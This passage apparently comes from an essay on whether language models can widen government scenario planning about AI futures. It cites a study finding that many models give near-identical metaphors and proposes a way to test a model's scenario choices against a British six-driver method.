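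Switching between models may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, comparing time to either a river or a weaver. If models answer questions about AI in 2030 in the same way, three agencies using three different models could get similar scenarios and mistake that for independent agreement. But a metaphor is a very short answer, and a long instruction that fixes the drivers might produce more variety. Neither study used any of the four techniques.

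The RAND review of AGI forecasting may be a more direct example. Language models wrote most of it, and it hardly develops the possibility of a stall. But human researchers directed the work, so the gap may not have come from the models.

An analyst could test a model on the British method by giving it the six drivers, asking it many times to pick five futures from the possible combinations, and counting how often it included capable AI with slow adoption, the combination that officials left out. She could then ask for combinations that no published set contains. If the model supplied some with a believable mechanism, it would widen the range of scenarios, regardless of its earlier choices.
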